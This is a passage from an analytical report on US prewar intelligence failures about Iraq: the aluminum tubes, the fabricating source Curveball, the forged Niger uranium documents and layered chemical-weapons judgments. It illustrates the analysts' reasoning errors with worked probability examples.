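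CIA analysts took the size of the order as a sign that Iraq was about to build a huge plant. But a plant with 25,000 centrifuges would also have needed 50,000 bearings, 25,000 outer casings and 50,000 end caps, many of them made from specialized materials that Iraq could not legally import. The agencies detected no purchases on this scale, although they had easily found the tube order. The magnets and balancing machines that worried DOE had other uses, and no one had evidence that Iraq had received them.

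The quantity made more sense for rockets. Iraq was making about 50 rockets a day, or roughly 10,000 a year, from tubes it had bought in the 1980s. Most of that stock had corroded, and by the end of 2002 only about 7,000 good tubes were left. An order of 60,000 would have lasted about six years at that rate. The order was large, but well under half of what Iraq had bought for the same program in the 1980s.

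### Tolerances, price and coating

A tolerance is how far a part may differ from its specified size. The CIA and DIA argued that Iraq was demanding far tighter tolerances than a rocket needed. Secretary of State Colin Powell made this argument to the UN Security Council in February 2003, when he asked why Iraq would keep refining something that would soon be "blown into shrapnel". Albright replied that the tube was the rocket's motor, not its warhead, and that even a small flaw in it could make the rocket explode on launch.

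The table gives the total variation allowed in each diameter, calculated from figures in *Nuclear*, a volume of the Iraq Survey Group's final report.

| Tube | Outer diameter (81.0 mm) | Inner diameter (74.4 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Italian rocket | 0.4 mm | 0.5 mm |
| Iraqi drawing, 1997 | 0.4 mm | 0.4 mm |
| Iraqi requirement after 2000 | 0.1 mm | 0.1 mm |
| Tubes made in Iraq, 2003 | 0.3 mm | 0.2 mm |

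The new tolerances were much stricter than the original rocket's, and DOE agreed that they seemed excessive. But they were looser than those Iraq had earlier required for centrifuge parts. Iraq would also have had to machine the tubes before using them as rotors, which would have removed the precise surfaces it had ordered. The tolerances were therefore odd whether the tubes were meant for rockets or centrifuges. NGIC's analysts called them excessive without knowing what the Nasser 81, the Medusa or comparable US rockets required.

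DOE told the Senate committee that inexperienced engineers often set tolerances too tightly when they copy someone else's equipment. Iraqi engineers had done this in the 1980s. Tighter tolerances can also make a rocket more accurate. US Navy engineers considered them for the Hydra 70 but decided it was cheaper and more effective to make the rocket spin faster as it left the launcher.

The CIA had also reached its conclusion before the strictest requirements appeared. It had already decided that the tubes Jordan seized in 2001 were for centrifuges, although they had rough interiors and looser tolerances than the tubes in later orders.

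The price was even weaker evidence. The NIE reported that Iraq had paid up to $17.50 a tube, and it treated this "high" price as a sign that the purchase was a priority. But a US manufacturer quoted DOE $19.27 a tube without the tight tolerances, so Iraq's top price was about 9% lower for a more exacting product. A smuggler could easily have paid that much for either rocket parts or rotors.

The evidence on the tubes' anodized coating favored rockets. The Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the coating would protect a centrifuge rotor from uranium hexafluoride, but according to Albright, bare aluminum already resists the gas, and Zippe's rotors had no coating. Iraq had left its tubes from the 1980s outdoors, where many corroded. An Iraqi university scientist found that they corroded partly because they were touching one another, and the rocket factory based its new coating and packing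 instructions on his recommendations.

### From "could" to "meant"

A CIA contractor spun one of the tubes at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and the agencies included the result in the NIE as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable for centrifuges. At that speed, the wall of an 81-millimeter tube moves at about 250 meters per second. Further tests in January 2003 at first suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that its contractors had mistaken failures of the test equipment for failures of the tubes. The contractors then sent corrected data, which the CIA took as proof that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute, or about 380 meters per second. Albright puts the practical limit for this alloy at about 400 meters per second. A former senior intelligence official told the commission that the tests were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline",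 and DOE did not accept the corrected findings.

Clear success in these tests would have revealed little about Iraq's plans, because rocket tubes of the same size and alloy would be just as strong and would pass too. The tests could weaken the CIA's case much more than strengthen it, since a clear failure would have nearly ruled out centrifuges.

Before the January tests, all the agencies had agreed that Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes. The CIA told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed about the tubes' most likely use, but stressed that they agreed centrifuges were possible. Many CIA and DIA analysts took this agreement as evidence that Iraq was starting to rebuild its nuclear program.

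But many of the tubes Iraq had bought in the 1980s could have been modified in the same way, and the IAEA found no sign that Iraq had diverted any of them to centrifuges. Iraq also had 500 tons of solid 7075 aluminum shafts, 120 millimeters wide, from which it could have made wider and therefore better rotors. It was using them to make rocket tubes when the war began. Iraq's rocket program already had plenty of material that could be used in centrifuges, so finding more was weak evidence of a nuclear program.

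Albright's account of one CIA analyst shows how easily evidence that the tubes could be used in a centrifuge can become an argument that they were meant for one. The analyst, whom the press called Joe, had worked on US centrifuges. In July 2001 he told the IAEA in Vienna that a shortened tube with a thinner wall would resemble an old Zippe rotor and have a similar mass. DOE experts had pointed out that his calculation omitted the end caps and an internal plate, whose weight made the assembled rotor too heavy. He compensated by reducing the wall from 3.3 millimeters to 1.0, which meant removing about two thirds of the metal. Critics began to think that the CIA had designed a centrifuge to fit the tubes.

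### The Medusa and the "cover story"

In early September 2002, as Congress was asking for the NIE, a CIA officer suggested getting the exact specifications of the Medusa to see whether the tubes could be for rockets. The CIA refused, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. Neither the CIA nor the DIA got the specifications until well after the invasion. The commission called this a "textbook example" of ending an investigation too early because of confidence in the answer.

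The CIA would have learned from the specifications that the tubes had the same basic dimensions as the Italian rocket, which would have undermined the claim that they were unsuitable for rockets. It would also have learned that Iraq's new tolerances were stricter than the original ones, which its analysts could have cited in support of their view. The decision not to get the specifications was a mistake because they were easy to get and could have changed the agency's mind.

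An exact match with the rocket's dimensions could still fit the centrifuge explanation if Iraq had chosen those dimensions to disguise centrifuge parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst is 80% sure Iraq wants centrifuges, and thinks a rocket buyer would have a 95% chance of ordering tubes that match exactly. If she gives a centrifuge buyer only a 2% chance of ordering matching tubes, the match should reduce her belief in centrifuges to about 8%. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that a centrifuge buyer would copy the rocket as a disguise, her belief should fall only to about 46%. The case for centrifuges therefore depended heavily on how likely such a disguise was.

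NGIC and the CIA treated Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a sign of guilt. NGIC called it "a poorly disguised cover story", reasoning that Iraq must have realized its nuclear plans were exposed. The CIA suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports of the agencies' disagreement. But Iraq would have given this explanation if it were true, and might also have given it to hide a centrifuge program, so the statement alone was weak evidence for either reading.

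Analysts could have checked the rocket explanation against facts that Iraq could not easily have invented. Iraq had declared the rocket and its alloy in 1996, years before anyone questioned the order. Rocket dimensions would also have been a bad disguise for centrifuge tubes, since tubes of that size would have made poor rotors and Iraq would still have been forbidden to import them. Ja'far Diya Ja'far, who had run Iraq's enrichment program before the Gulf War, later told American investigators that rockets would not have been a very useful cover because Iraq had difficulty importing anything.

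The CIA also argued that Iraq had made the purchases in great secrecy. But Iraq's traders faxed the exact specifications to foreign companies and sometimes sought bids on public websites for the aluminum industry. One trader used a code name, but he told inspectors that his contract carried no special security instructions. Iraq had been much more secretive when it bought centrifuge parts before 1991.

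### What the investigators found, and what they could not explain

The Iraq Survey Group found no program to design a centrifuge around the tubes. It traced their tight tolerances to a committee that Iraq's head of military industry, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, had set up in 2000. The committee blamed the Nasser 81 rocket's inaccuracy partly on differences in mass between rockets, so it reduced the permitted variation in a tube's mass from ±150 grams to ±30 grams.

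Some of the engineering was poor. According to people from the rocket program, committee members tightened specifications without studying why the rockets scattered, because Huwaysh wanted quick results and they wanted to look effective. Engineers also feared having to pay for rejected parts, which could have put them in prison. The requirement for even tube walls was reportedly twice as strict as necessary, because the factory wanted to be sure the finished tubes would pass military inspection. Several engineers thought Iraq should drop the rocket, but the army already had launchers for it.

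The group acknowledged facts that did not fit this account neatly. Iraq had long used tubes that fell short of the new standard. In 2002 it began making its own tubes and successfully fired rockets with them, and in January 2003 the army approved the looser specifications. Yet Iraq was still negotiating with a Syrian company for high-specification tubes when the war began. It had also told the IAEA, wrongly, that measurements of its older rockets met the new standard. A foreign intelligence service reported that a potential supplier had been asked about tubes 84 millimeters wide, too large for the rocket launcher, but the group could not establish that Iraq was behind the inquiry.

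The continued search abroad is the strongest of these points for the centrifuge reading, because Iraq no longer seemed to need imported tubes for its rockets. The group attributed the search mainly to bureaucratic inertia and fear of Huwaysh. Domestic production was also slow and expensive, and the army approved the looser specifications so late that the new drawings had probably not reached the people dealing with foreign suppliers. This explanation is unproven but plausible, and it fits the absence of centrifuge designs and of large orders for other centrifuge parts, which would still need explaining if the tubes were meant for centrifuges.

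The group also relied on interviews with Iraqi officials, who had obvious reasons to deny a banned program. The most credible denial came from Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the centrifuge program before the Gulf War. After the invasion he handed over centrifuge parts and about 200 design drawings that he had hidden from inspectors, but he still said he knew of no plan to use the tubes in centrifuges. He wanted the United States to take in his family, and he had little to gain by contradicting the CIA. He also undercut the CIA's argument that Iraq would fall back on a simpler machine. He said he would have rebuilt the designs he had already tested and would have hesitated "a million times" before changing a rotor's size.

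By March 2005, CIA analysts agreed that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but the agency had still not published a reassessment.

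## Curveball and the Niger documents: how unreliable sources were accepted

US analysts could measure the aluminum tubes and spin them in a laboratory, but they could not question Curveball, the source of most of their evidence that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological agent. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* calls the agencies' heavy reliance on him the primary reason they misjudged Iraq's biological program.

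### A witness at third hand

Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, arrived in Munich from North Africa in November 1999 and asked for asylum (Prados, 2007, *The Record on Curveball*). His application led to interviews with the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, which shared his claims with the Americans.

Curveball said he was a chemical engineer and that his government office had begun a secret project in 1995 to make biological agent in mobile plants, out of the inspectors' sight. He claimed that Iraq had several of these plants and that one had started production as early as 1997. He also claimed to have been present in 1998 when an accident during a production run killed 12 workers.

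The BND would not let American officers question Curveball. It told them that he would refuse to speak to Americans, and several times that he spoke no English. Instead, it passed its reports to the Defense HUMINT Service, the human-intelligence arm of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which distributed almost 100 of them to other US agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. Curveball spoke in Arabic and English, the Germans recorded his statements in German, and the DIA translated them into English.

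Source validation means checking that a source had the access he claims, is reliable and is not under someone else's control. Defense HUMINT did not attempt it. One of its officials told the commission that the service was only a "conduit" and that a source was validated if analysts believed his information. Analysts can judge whether a story is consistent, technically plausible and in keeping with the job the source claimed, but they cannot tell from the story whether he really held it. The commission accepted that validation is harder when another country controls the source, but noted that the CIA's clandestine service, which runs agents abroad, routinely attempts it.

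In February 2003 a CIA office told Defense HUMINT that it was worried because no one had vetted Curveball. A division chief at Defense HUMINT wrote to a subordinate that he was "shocked" by the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable. The reply, which went to the CIA by mistake, complained that the CIA was "up to their old tricks".

### How plausible detail passed for reliability

Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's center for weapons analysis, examined Curveball's reports when they appeared in early 2000. They compared his account with earlier intelligence, including satellite images, and found it plausible. His technical descriptions were detailed, and US contractors who reproduced his design found that it worked. UNSCOM had also found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation". One analyst told the commission that there was nothing "obviously wrong" with Curveball's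 information.

These checks showed that Iraq could have built such plants. They were much weaker evidence that it had built them, or that Curveball had seen them, since an engineer can describe a workable machine that nobody has made. The images confirmed that some buildings were where he said they were, but he could have learned that from visits or public sources.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the defectors who tell such stories are honest. An honest defector gives a technically sound account 90% of the time, and a dishonest one with some engineering knowledge gives one 60% of the time. Out of 100 defectors, 45 honest and 30 dishonest ones would pass a technical review, so passing raises the chance that a defector is honest only from 50% to 60%.

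Checking whether Curveball was in Iraq on the dates he gave would be much more diagnostic. If 95% of honest defectors and 10% of dishonest ones passed that check, passing it would raise the chance that he was honest from 50% to about 90%, and failing it would lower the chance to about 5%. The US agencies had no such check on him before the war.

The October 2002 NIE described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies "deemed credible". The commission thought this meant only that his reporting was technically plausible, but a reader outside the agencies would have understood that he could be trusted. The NIE did not mention that the agencies had never had direct access to him, or that he was known to be difficult to handle.

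### The warnings before the estimate

The CIA received several warnings about Curveball before the NIE or around the time of its publication.

| Date | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A Defense Department official on loan to the CIA met Curveball to see whether he had been exposed to, or vaccinated against, a biological agent. The result was inconclusive, but he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover | The official passed on these concerns informally, and WINPAC's analysts heard that he might be an alcoholic. The official emailed them to supervisors in the clandestine service on February 4, 2003 |
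| Early 2001 | The BND reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him | WINPAC's analysts saw the messages, but analysts outside the CIA did not |
| 2001 | Two foreign services noted that satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used | Analysts "set that information aside" and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive US intelligence |
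| April 2002 | Another foreign service that received his reports found inconsistencies in them and thought some of his behavior typical of fabricators | Analysts knew of this but kept their confidence in him. The service itself still officially backed his reporting |
| Late September or early October 2002 | A BND representative told a CIA division chief that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator | The division chief says he told three CIA offices, but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed there were other sources |

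The warnings about Curveball's drinking and disappearances were weak evidence against his story, since an unstable person can still tell the truth. His good English mattered more. The BND had refused a meeting partly because, it said, he spoke no English, so the Americans now had reason to doubt what it told them about him.

Readers could find support for either view in the April 2002 message, in which the service said it was "inclined to believe" much of his reporting because of its technical detail.

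The wall was the most serious warning, because it contradicted something Curveball said he had seen. He had named the site, Djerf al-Naddaf, as an important location for the mobile plants, but the wall would have stopped trailers from moving in and out as he described. Iraq might have built a temporary wall as a deception, but analysts had no evidence of this. They should have lowered their confidence in him until someone had checked that explanation.

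Curveball later described another warning, this one within the German service. According to a DefenceTalk report on his 2011 interview with the Guardian, he said that the BND had confronted him with denials from his former boss and had continued to take him seriously after he went back on his story. He is a poor witness, but if this is true, the Germans had evidence about his access that was far more useful than the technical reviews. The commission did not list this warning among those that reached the CIA.

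### The argument in December 2002

The commission did not name the CIA officers in the clandestine service who doubted Curveball, but Prados identifies them as Tyler Drumheller, the chief of the European division, and Margaret Henoch, who worked under him. Drumheller had met the BND representative because James Pavitt, the head of the clandestine service, wanted access to Curveball.

On December 18, with a major speech on Iraq's weapons expected, an executive assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, met Henoch to discuss using Curveball's information in public. Henoch's division asked the BND again that afternoon to let Americans question him. The BND refused two days later, but agreed that the Americans could use his information publicly as long as they protected the source.

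The assistant called a second meeting on December 19 to settle how the CIA judged Curveball's reporting. Henoch had already written to colleagues that Curveball probably had some access to some of the information, but had been "embellishing, a bit" when he needed help with resettlement. At the meeting she argued that the CIA should not rely on him because no one had vetted him and because his reporting had improved markedly over time, then declined once he received the equivalent of a green card. She says she also repeated what the BND representative had told Drumheller.

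A WINPAC analyst argued just as strongly that Curveball was reliable, because his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. She doubted that Henoch knew the reporting well enough to judge it. Henoch replied that the supporting information showed only that Curveball had been to the location, not that he knew of any weapons work there.

The assistant told the commission that he regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and looked to her for answers. She knew the reports best, but the dispute was about whether Curveball was telling the truth, and the officers who dealt with the BND had information about that which technical expertise could not replace. WINPAC had also used his claims in the NIE, which gave it a stake in defending them.

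The next day, the assistant drafted a memorandum saying that the agencies had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review". He listed the technical detail, the working design, the confirmed buildings, the UNSCOM documents and a second émigré's report. Further down, he noted that the BND refused access to Curveball and might be "downgrading its own evaluation" of him. The assistant understood how much depended on Curveball's credibility. He told the commission that without Curveball, the agencies would have had one other human source on the mobile plants, "but not much more".

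### Powell's speech and the conflicting recollections

In late January 2003, Powell began preparing his speech to the UN Security Council and spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful claims from it. On January 27, the CIA's station in Germany reported that the BND had been unable to verify Curveball's information, and advised headquarters to consider very seriously whether to use it on such an important subject. Drumheller's office then told McLaughlin's assistant that the BND could not vouch for the information and worried that Curveball might not have had direct access.

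Drumheller and Henoch say they also warned the CIA's leaders in person. The people they say they warned remember things differently.

| Event | Those who say they gave or received a warning | Those who dispute or do not recall it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drumheller's lunch with the BND representative, autumn 2002 | Drumheller: the representative feared that Curveball was a fabricator | Tenet's memoir: the representative later denied this, and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information no one could verify | Henoch recalls passing on the warning on December 19 |
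| Meeting with Pavitt and his deputy, December 2002 | Henoch: Pavitt told her she was not qualified to judge Curveball, and that analysts should decide | Neither man recalls the meeting | Pavitt agreed that he would have left the decision to analysts |
| Meeting with McLaughlin before the speech | Drumheller: he said Curveball might be a fabricator, and McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true" | McLaughlin recalls no such meeting, and his calendar does not show one | Henoch and Pavitt remember Drumheller telling them about it |
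| Telephone call with Tenet, February 4 | Drumheller: he said the German reporting had problems, and Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted | Tenet says he called for a phone number and that they did not discuss Curveball | Both agree that they spoke that night |

The commission was confident that doubts reached McLaughlin, but less sure that he heard them in full. McLaughlin remembered asking the WINPAC analyst about Curveball in January or February and receiving strong assurances, so he probably knew that someone had raised a question. He and Tenet both said it was inconceivable that they would have knowingly let doubtful information into the speech.

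The commission also noticed that officers' criticism of Curveball became milder in writing and as it moved up the CIA. In the emails it quoted, officers in Drumheller's division raised questions about vetting, access and verification but did not use the word "fabricator". On February 3, McLaughlin's assistant was still asking about Curveball's "current status/whereabouts". He wanted to avoid "unwelcome surprises" after the speech, such as Curveball talking to the press or newspapers questioning his credibility.

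The commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had passed the doubts to Powell. On February 5, he told the Security Council that an Iraqi defector had given an eyewitness account of the mobile plants, and that other sources had corroborated it. He showed illustrations of the plants and described the accident that killed 12 people. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* identifies Curveball as the main source for both. Powell later criticized the CIA and the DIA for failing to tell him that the source was unreliable, according to the Maldives Independent's *Former senior US officials admit Iraqi WMD source was unreliable* (2011).

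### How the story collapsed

Coalition forces found two trailers in Iraq in April and May 2003 that seemed to match Curveball's description. In May the CIA described them as probable biological agent plants, and Prados reports that it published a joint paper about them with the DIA. When Curveball saw photographs of the trailers, he pointed out components that he said were like those in the plants he had described. The analysts were relying on an unverified witness to identify the trailers while using the trailers to support his account, so they had no independent confirmation. Within days INR objected to calling the trailers weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group examined them at length and concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built them only to produce hydrogen.

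That summer, investigators looked for the people Curveball had named as members of the mobile program. All of them denied knowing anything about it, and none of its supposed designers knew who he was. In September, WINPAC analysts interviewed his former supervisors, who said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the project had begun. Relatives said he had been abroad for much of the time between 1995 and 1999, including at the time of the supposed accident.

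By the end of October, the analysts who had done this work told the head of the ISG that Curveball's reporting was "all false". CIA headquarters and other WINPAC analysts still defended it. Most changed their minds in January 2004, when the CIA obtained travel records showing that he had been outside Iraq when he claimed to be working on the program.

According to the CIA's inspector general, the agency was slow to back away from Curveball's claims because managers wanted the ISG to finish its work, efforts to get access to Curveball were continuing, and analysts disagreed. These grounds for delay were partly reasonable, but WINPAC analysts told the commission that managers also worried about how a reversal would look to the CIA's leaders and the administration. The Los Angeles Times reported that one analyst who had argued in late 2003 that Curveball was lying had to leave his office.

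The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, according to the commission, though the newspaper dates the interview to May. His interviewers confronted him with the satellite images of the wall, and he could not or would not explain it. In May the CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled all his reports, about three years after two foreign services pointed out the wall.

Curveball admitted publicly in February 2011 that he had lied. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported that he told the Guardian he had seen a chance to "fabricate something to topple the regime". He repeated the admission to the BBC the following year, according to RNZ's *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs* (2012). The CIA had suspected that he lied to win permanent asylum, which fits Henoch's observation that he became less helpful once he could stay in Germany. His own explanation is more flattering, but he could have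 had both motives. His admission was not entirely clear, because he also told the Guardian, "Maybe I was right, maybe I was not right". The travel records and the denials by his supposed colleagues are better evidence than his admission that he invented the story.

### A fabricator whose report stayed in use

Three other people had each provided a single report of mobile plants, and analysts thought these reports corroborated Curveball's. One was an asylum seeker who reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities, then contradicted this in October 2003. CIA analysts asked Defense HUMINT to find out why, but it gave them no further information and never recalled or corrected his report. Another source said that Iraq had mounted fermentation units on trucks and railway cars.

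The remaining source came from the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group led by Ahmad Chalabi that had campaigned for years for Saddam's overthrow. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. Defense HUMINT first questioned him in February 2002. A foreign intelligence service and the CIA's clandestine service soon judged him a fabricator, and Defense HUMINT issued a notice saying so that May but did not recall his report. Analysts resumed using the report in July and relied on it in the NIE, and it was among the sources for Powell's speech.

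Defense HUMINT had sent out the warning as a separate document, without attaching it to the original report in the agencies' computer systems. An analyst who found the report had to remember the warning and realize that it applied, which was hard because reports did not always clearly identify their sources. A Defense HUMINT division chief who knew about the warning attended the February 2 and 3 meetings where officials checked Powell's speech. He said nothing because he did not know that the passage drew on the same man.

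Many people suspected that the INC had also coached Curveball, but the CIA's postwar investigations found no connection between them. The CIA did conclude that the INC had directed another defector, whose claim about a possible new nuclear facility appeared in the NIE. The agency judged that the two INC sources had a "negligible" effect on the agencies' overall conclusions. This is plausible because Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and this defector only one. Failing to withdraw his report was still serious, because the agencies already knew he was lying and could have removed it without any new investigation.

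### The Niger documents

The agencies also accepted a foreign intelligence service's claims about a uranium deal between Niger and Iraq. Between October 2001 and March 2002, the CIA distributed three reports based on these claims without naming the service. According to the reports, Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons a year of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that needs much more processing before it can be used in a reactor or weapon. The CIA presented part of one report as the "verbatim text" of the agreement.

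INR found the first report "highly suspect", according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. A French-led consortium controlled Niger's uranium mines, and INR's analysts thought Iraq would be "bound to be caught". The supposed yearly shipment was about a sixth of Niger's output of some 3,000 tons. One of the analysts asked whether the source could take a polygraph test. The CIA's clandestine service told a CIA analyst that the source was "very credible", although the foreign intelligence service had told it nothing about who he was. When the committee reported in 2004, the CIA still did not know how that service had obtained the information.

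After Vice President Dick Cheney asked about the deal, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger in February 2002. Former officials told him they knew of no contract with Iraq. But a former prime minister said he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium sales, and had let the matter drop because of UN sanctions. CIA and DIA analysts discounted the denials, reasoning that Niger would deny a deal whether or not there was one. That reasoning was sound, but the meeting was weak evidence for a contract, since at most it suggested that Iraq had been interested in buying uranium the year before the supposed agreement.

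The NIE stated that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium, but noted that the agencies could not confirm whether it had succeeded. The key judgments omitted the claim because most agencies did not consider it central to their case. The officer in charge of the nuclear section kept it in the main text "for completeness", so that nobody could accuse the agencies of failing to link related evidence. INR called the claim "highly dubious", but editors accidentally moved this dissent into the annex on aluminum tubes, about 60 pages away.

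On October 9, 2002, about a week after the agencies finished the NIE, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of documents on the supposed deal. The journalist's source had wanted 15,000 euros for them. CIA officers in Rome saw the papers but did not keep copies or send them to headquarters, because the embassy was sending them to the State Department. An INR analyst became suspicious almost immediately. One document in the package described a joint military campaign by several countries, including both Iraq and Iran, and it carried the same odd stamp as the uranium papers.

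INR offered copies of the Niger documents to the other agencies at a meeting on October 16. Someone from the CIA apparently took a set and filed it in a vault, where the agency's inspector general later found it. CIA analysts did not ask for the documents because they thought they already had the text of the agreement and would learn nothing new. This was a mistake, because even an accurate transcript cannot show whether a document's signatures, letterhead and stamps are genuine. WINPAC requested copies only in January 2003, after the INR analyst had told colleagues that the agreement was "probably a hoax", and received them on January 16.

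In October, Tenet had persuaded the White House to remove a line about African uranium from a speech by President Bush because his analysts thought the reporting was weak. In his State of the Union address on January 28, Bush attributed a similar claim to the British government, which had published it in September. This time, no one in the intelligence agencies asked the White House to take it out. CIA and White House officials discussed the line beforehand, but both sides said they had talked about protecting sources, not about whether the claim was true. Tenet testified that he never read the speech.

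The United States gave the documents to the IAEA on February 4, nearly four months after the embassy had received them. The inspectors quickly concluded they were forged. The signatures were false, officials had the wrong titles, and the agreement cited an outdated law. One document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday.

The same mistake was in one of the three reports the CIA had distributed by March 2002, ten months before the State of the Union address. A wrong weekday can be a clerical slip and would not have proved forgery on its own. But two of the seven officials named in the reports had not held the positions given for them, and together these errors should have led analysts to ask for the original papers.

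The CIA recalled the three reports in early April 2003, after the invasion had begun. Although the Niger documents were forged, the agencies still had other reports of Iraqi interest in buying uranium from Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a French official had told the State Department in November 2002 that France believed Iraq had tried to buy it from Niger. But on June 17, CIA analysts told Tenet that, without the Niger documents, they no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium from abroad.

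## How thin evidence became a high-confidence estimate

Analysts relied on some weak human sources and many satellite pictures of trucks to conclude that Iraq had resumed making mustard gas and nerve agents. They had no source on chemical weapons comparable to Curveball. As late as 2001 the agencies had seen no evidence of large-scale production. But in October 2002 they judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons and said it had probably made much of its stockpile within the past year.

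### From trucks to a stockpile

From March 2002 the pictures showed trucks moving material in and out of ammunition depots. At about eleven sites, according to *Case Study*, analysts saw signs they associated with chemical weapons. The most important sign was the "Samarra-type" truck, a distinctive tanker that had regularly accompanied Iraq's chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts also saw security arrangements they linked to the Special Republican Guard, which they believed protected Iraq's banned weapons. At one or more sites the Iraqis had graded the topsoil, which looked like an attempt to hide something.

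The tankers mattered because crews could use them for decontamination, so they might indicate that chemical weapons were nearby. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, noted that crews could also use them for fire control, an ordinary precaution at an ammunition depot. The table shows how analysts got from the tankers to the stockpile, with a less alarming explanation for each conclusion.

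| Conclusion | Why analysts drew it | What else could explain the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The tankers were there for decontamination | Iraq had used the same type with chemical weapons before 1991 | Water supply or firefighting |
| The trucks were moving chemical weapons | Tankers, unusual security and other signs appeared at the depots | Movements of conventional ammunition |
| Iraq had resumed production | Shipments were so frequent that the weapons seemed to have reached army units already | Weapons left over from before 1991, or fewer shipments than analysts thought |
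| Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of agent, much of it new | Gaps in Iraq's records and estimates of its capacity gave the size, and the shipments gave the age | Poor records and no new production |

Even if the weapons had been real, the shipments would have been weak evidence that Iraq was making more. The agencies already believed that Iraq had kept 10 to 100 tons of old agent, and an army can move old shells without making new ones. Analysts discounted this possibility because they thought they saw so many shipments, so their claim about production depended on how many there really were.

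Analysts based their upper limit of 500 tons of chemical agent on practical considerations, such as the size of Iraq's stocks before the Gulf War and its limited means of delivery. Two discoveries in 1998 had also strengthened their belief in hidden stocks. US tests found traces of VX on fragments of an Iraqi missile warhead, although Iraq had denied ever putting VX into weapons. Inspectors found an Iraqi air force document showing that Iraq had used far fewer chemical munitions against Iran than analysts had thought, so more might be left. Both discoveries concerned weapons made before 1991.

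After the war, government imagery analysts re-examined the Al Musayyib barracks, one of the sites with the strongest signs, using the Iraq Survey Group's (ISG) inspections and interviews with former commanders. They concluded that the trucks had been doing conventional maintenance and supply work and that the graded soil could be routine. They could not confirm that the security was connected to the Special Republican Guard, and for some other signs they could neither confirm nor rule out an innocent explanation. The former commanders had reasons to deny a banned program, but the ISG also found no chemical munitions at either of the two sites it inspected in depth.

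Analysts thought that human sources supported the pictures. They considered none of these reports highly reliable and only six moderately reliable, and some contained obvious signs that they were unreliable. An Iraqi chemist who said that Iraq had made tons of VX in mobile laboratories also claimed that it had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts knew the combined weapon was absurd and doubted that mobile laboratories could make so much VX, but they kept the parts of his story that seemed plausible. Another source described a castor oil factory that could make the nerve agent sarin. Castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, so analysts took him to mean that the factory could make both.

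When the analysts corrected the source's technical mistake, they gave up a reason to doubt him. Such corrections can be reasonable, because a truthful witness may know little chemistry, but people who invent stories make the same kind of mistake. Intercepted communications helped even less. The agencies originally cited more than two dozen such reports, but a later review found that only a handful contained anything usable.

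### More trucks or more pictures

In 2000 an internal study recommended shifting some US satellite time from military targets around Iraq's no-fly zones, which American and allied aircraft patrolled, to suspected weapons sites. Imaging of the weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002. It expanded in March 2002, the month analysts began to notice the shipments, but they did not know how large the increase was.

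Suppose trucks visit a depot on one day in ten, year after year. If a satellite photographs the depot on 30 days one year and 80 days the next, it will catch trucks about three times in the first year and eight times in the second. An analyst who counts sightings will think traffic has more than doubled, although nothing has changed. To avoid this mistake, she has to divide the sightings by the number of pictures, and she needs enough earlier pictures for a comparison.

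An increase in sightings at suspect sites that satellites had already been photographing regularly could reflect a change in Iraq's behavior. Analysts had no baseline for ordinary ammunition depots such as Al Musayyib, which nobody had linked to chemical or biological weapons before 2002 and which satellites had seldom photographed.

In *Case Study*, the commission concluded that the extra pictures may have accounted for at least part of the increase in traffic, but it published no figures for sightings per picture that would show whether traffic had really grown. It may well have, because the agencies had seen Iraqi army units dispersing after September 11, 2001, apparently in expectation of an American attack. But an army preparing for an attack would move conventional ammunition too, so even a real increase would have been poor evidence of chemical weapons.

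### Layering

The Senate Intelligence Committee used the chemical judgment as an example of "layering", which it defined as building an assessment mainly on previous judgments without substantial new reporting. The committee criticized analysts for not carrying the uncertainty of each judgment into the next, though it considered layering itself legitimate and often useful.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst is 80% sure the tankers were there for decontamination. If they were, she is 80% sure that the trucks were moving chemical weapons. If so, she is 80% sure that Iraq had resumed production, and if it had, she is 80% sure that it had built up a large new stockpile. The chance that she is right about all four is:

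0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.41

Each judgment looks fairly safe, but the probability that all of them are right is below 50%. A reader told only that Iraq "probably" has a large new stockpile will assume a probability much nearer 80%.

Iraq could have had the stockpile even if the analyst had misread the trucks. If she gives that a 20% chance, the total probability rises to 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.20, or about 53%. If one of her judgments fails, she can still keep some belief in the stockpile, but only as far as she has evidence that doesn't depend on that judgment. For renewed production in Iraq, that evidence was mainly the weak human reports and Iraq's purchases of dual-use chemicals and equipment.

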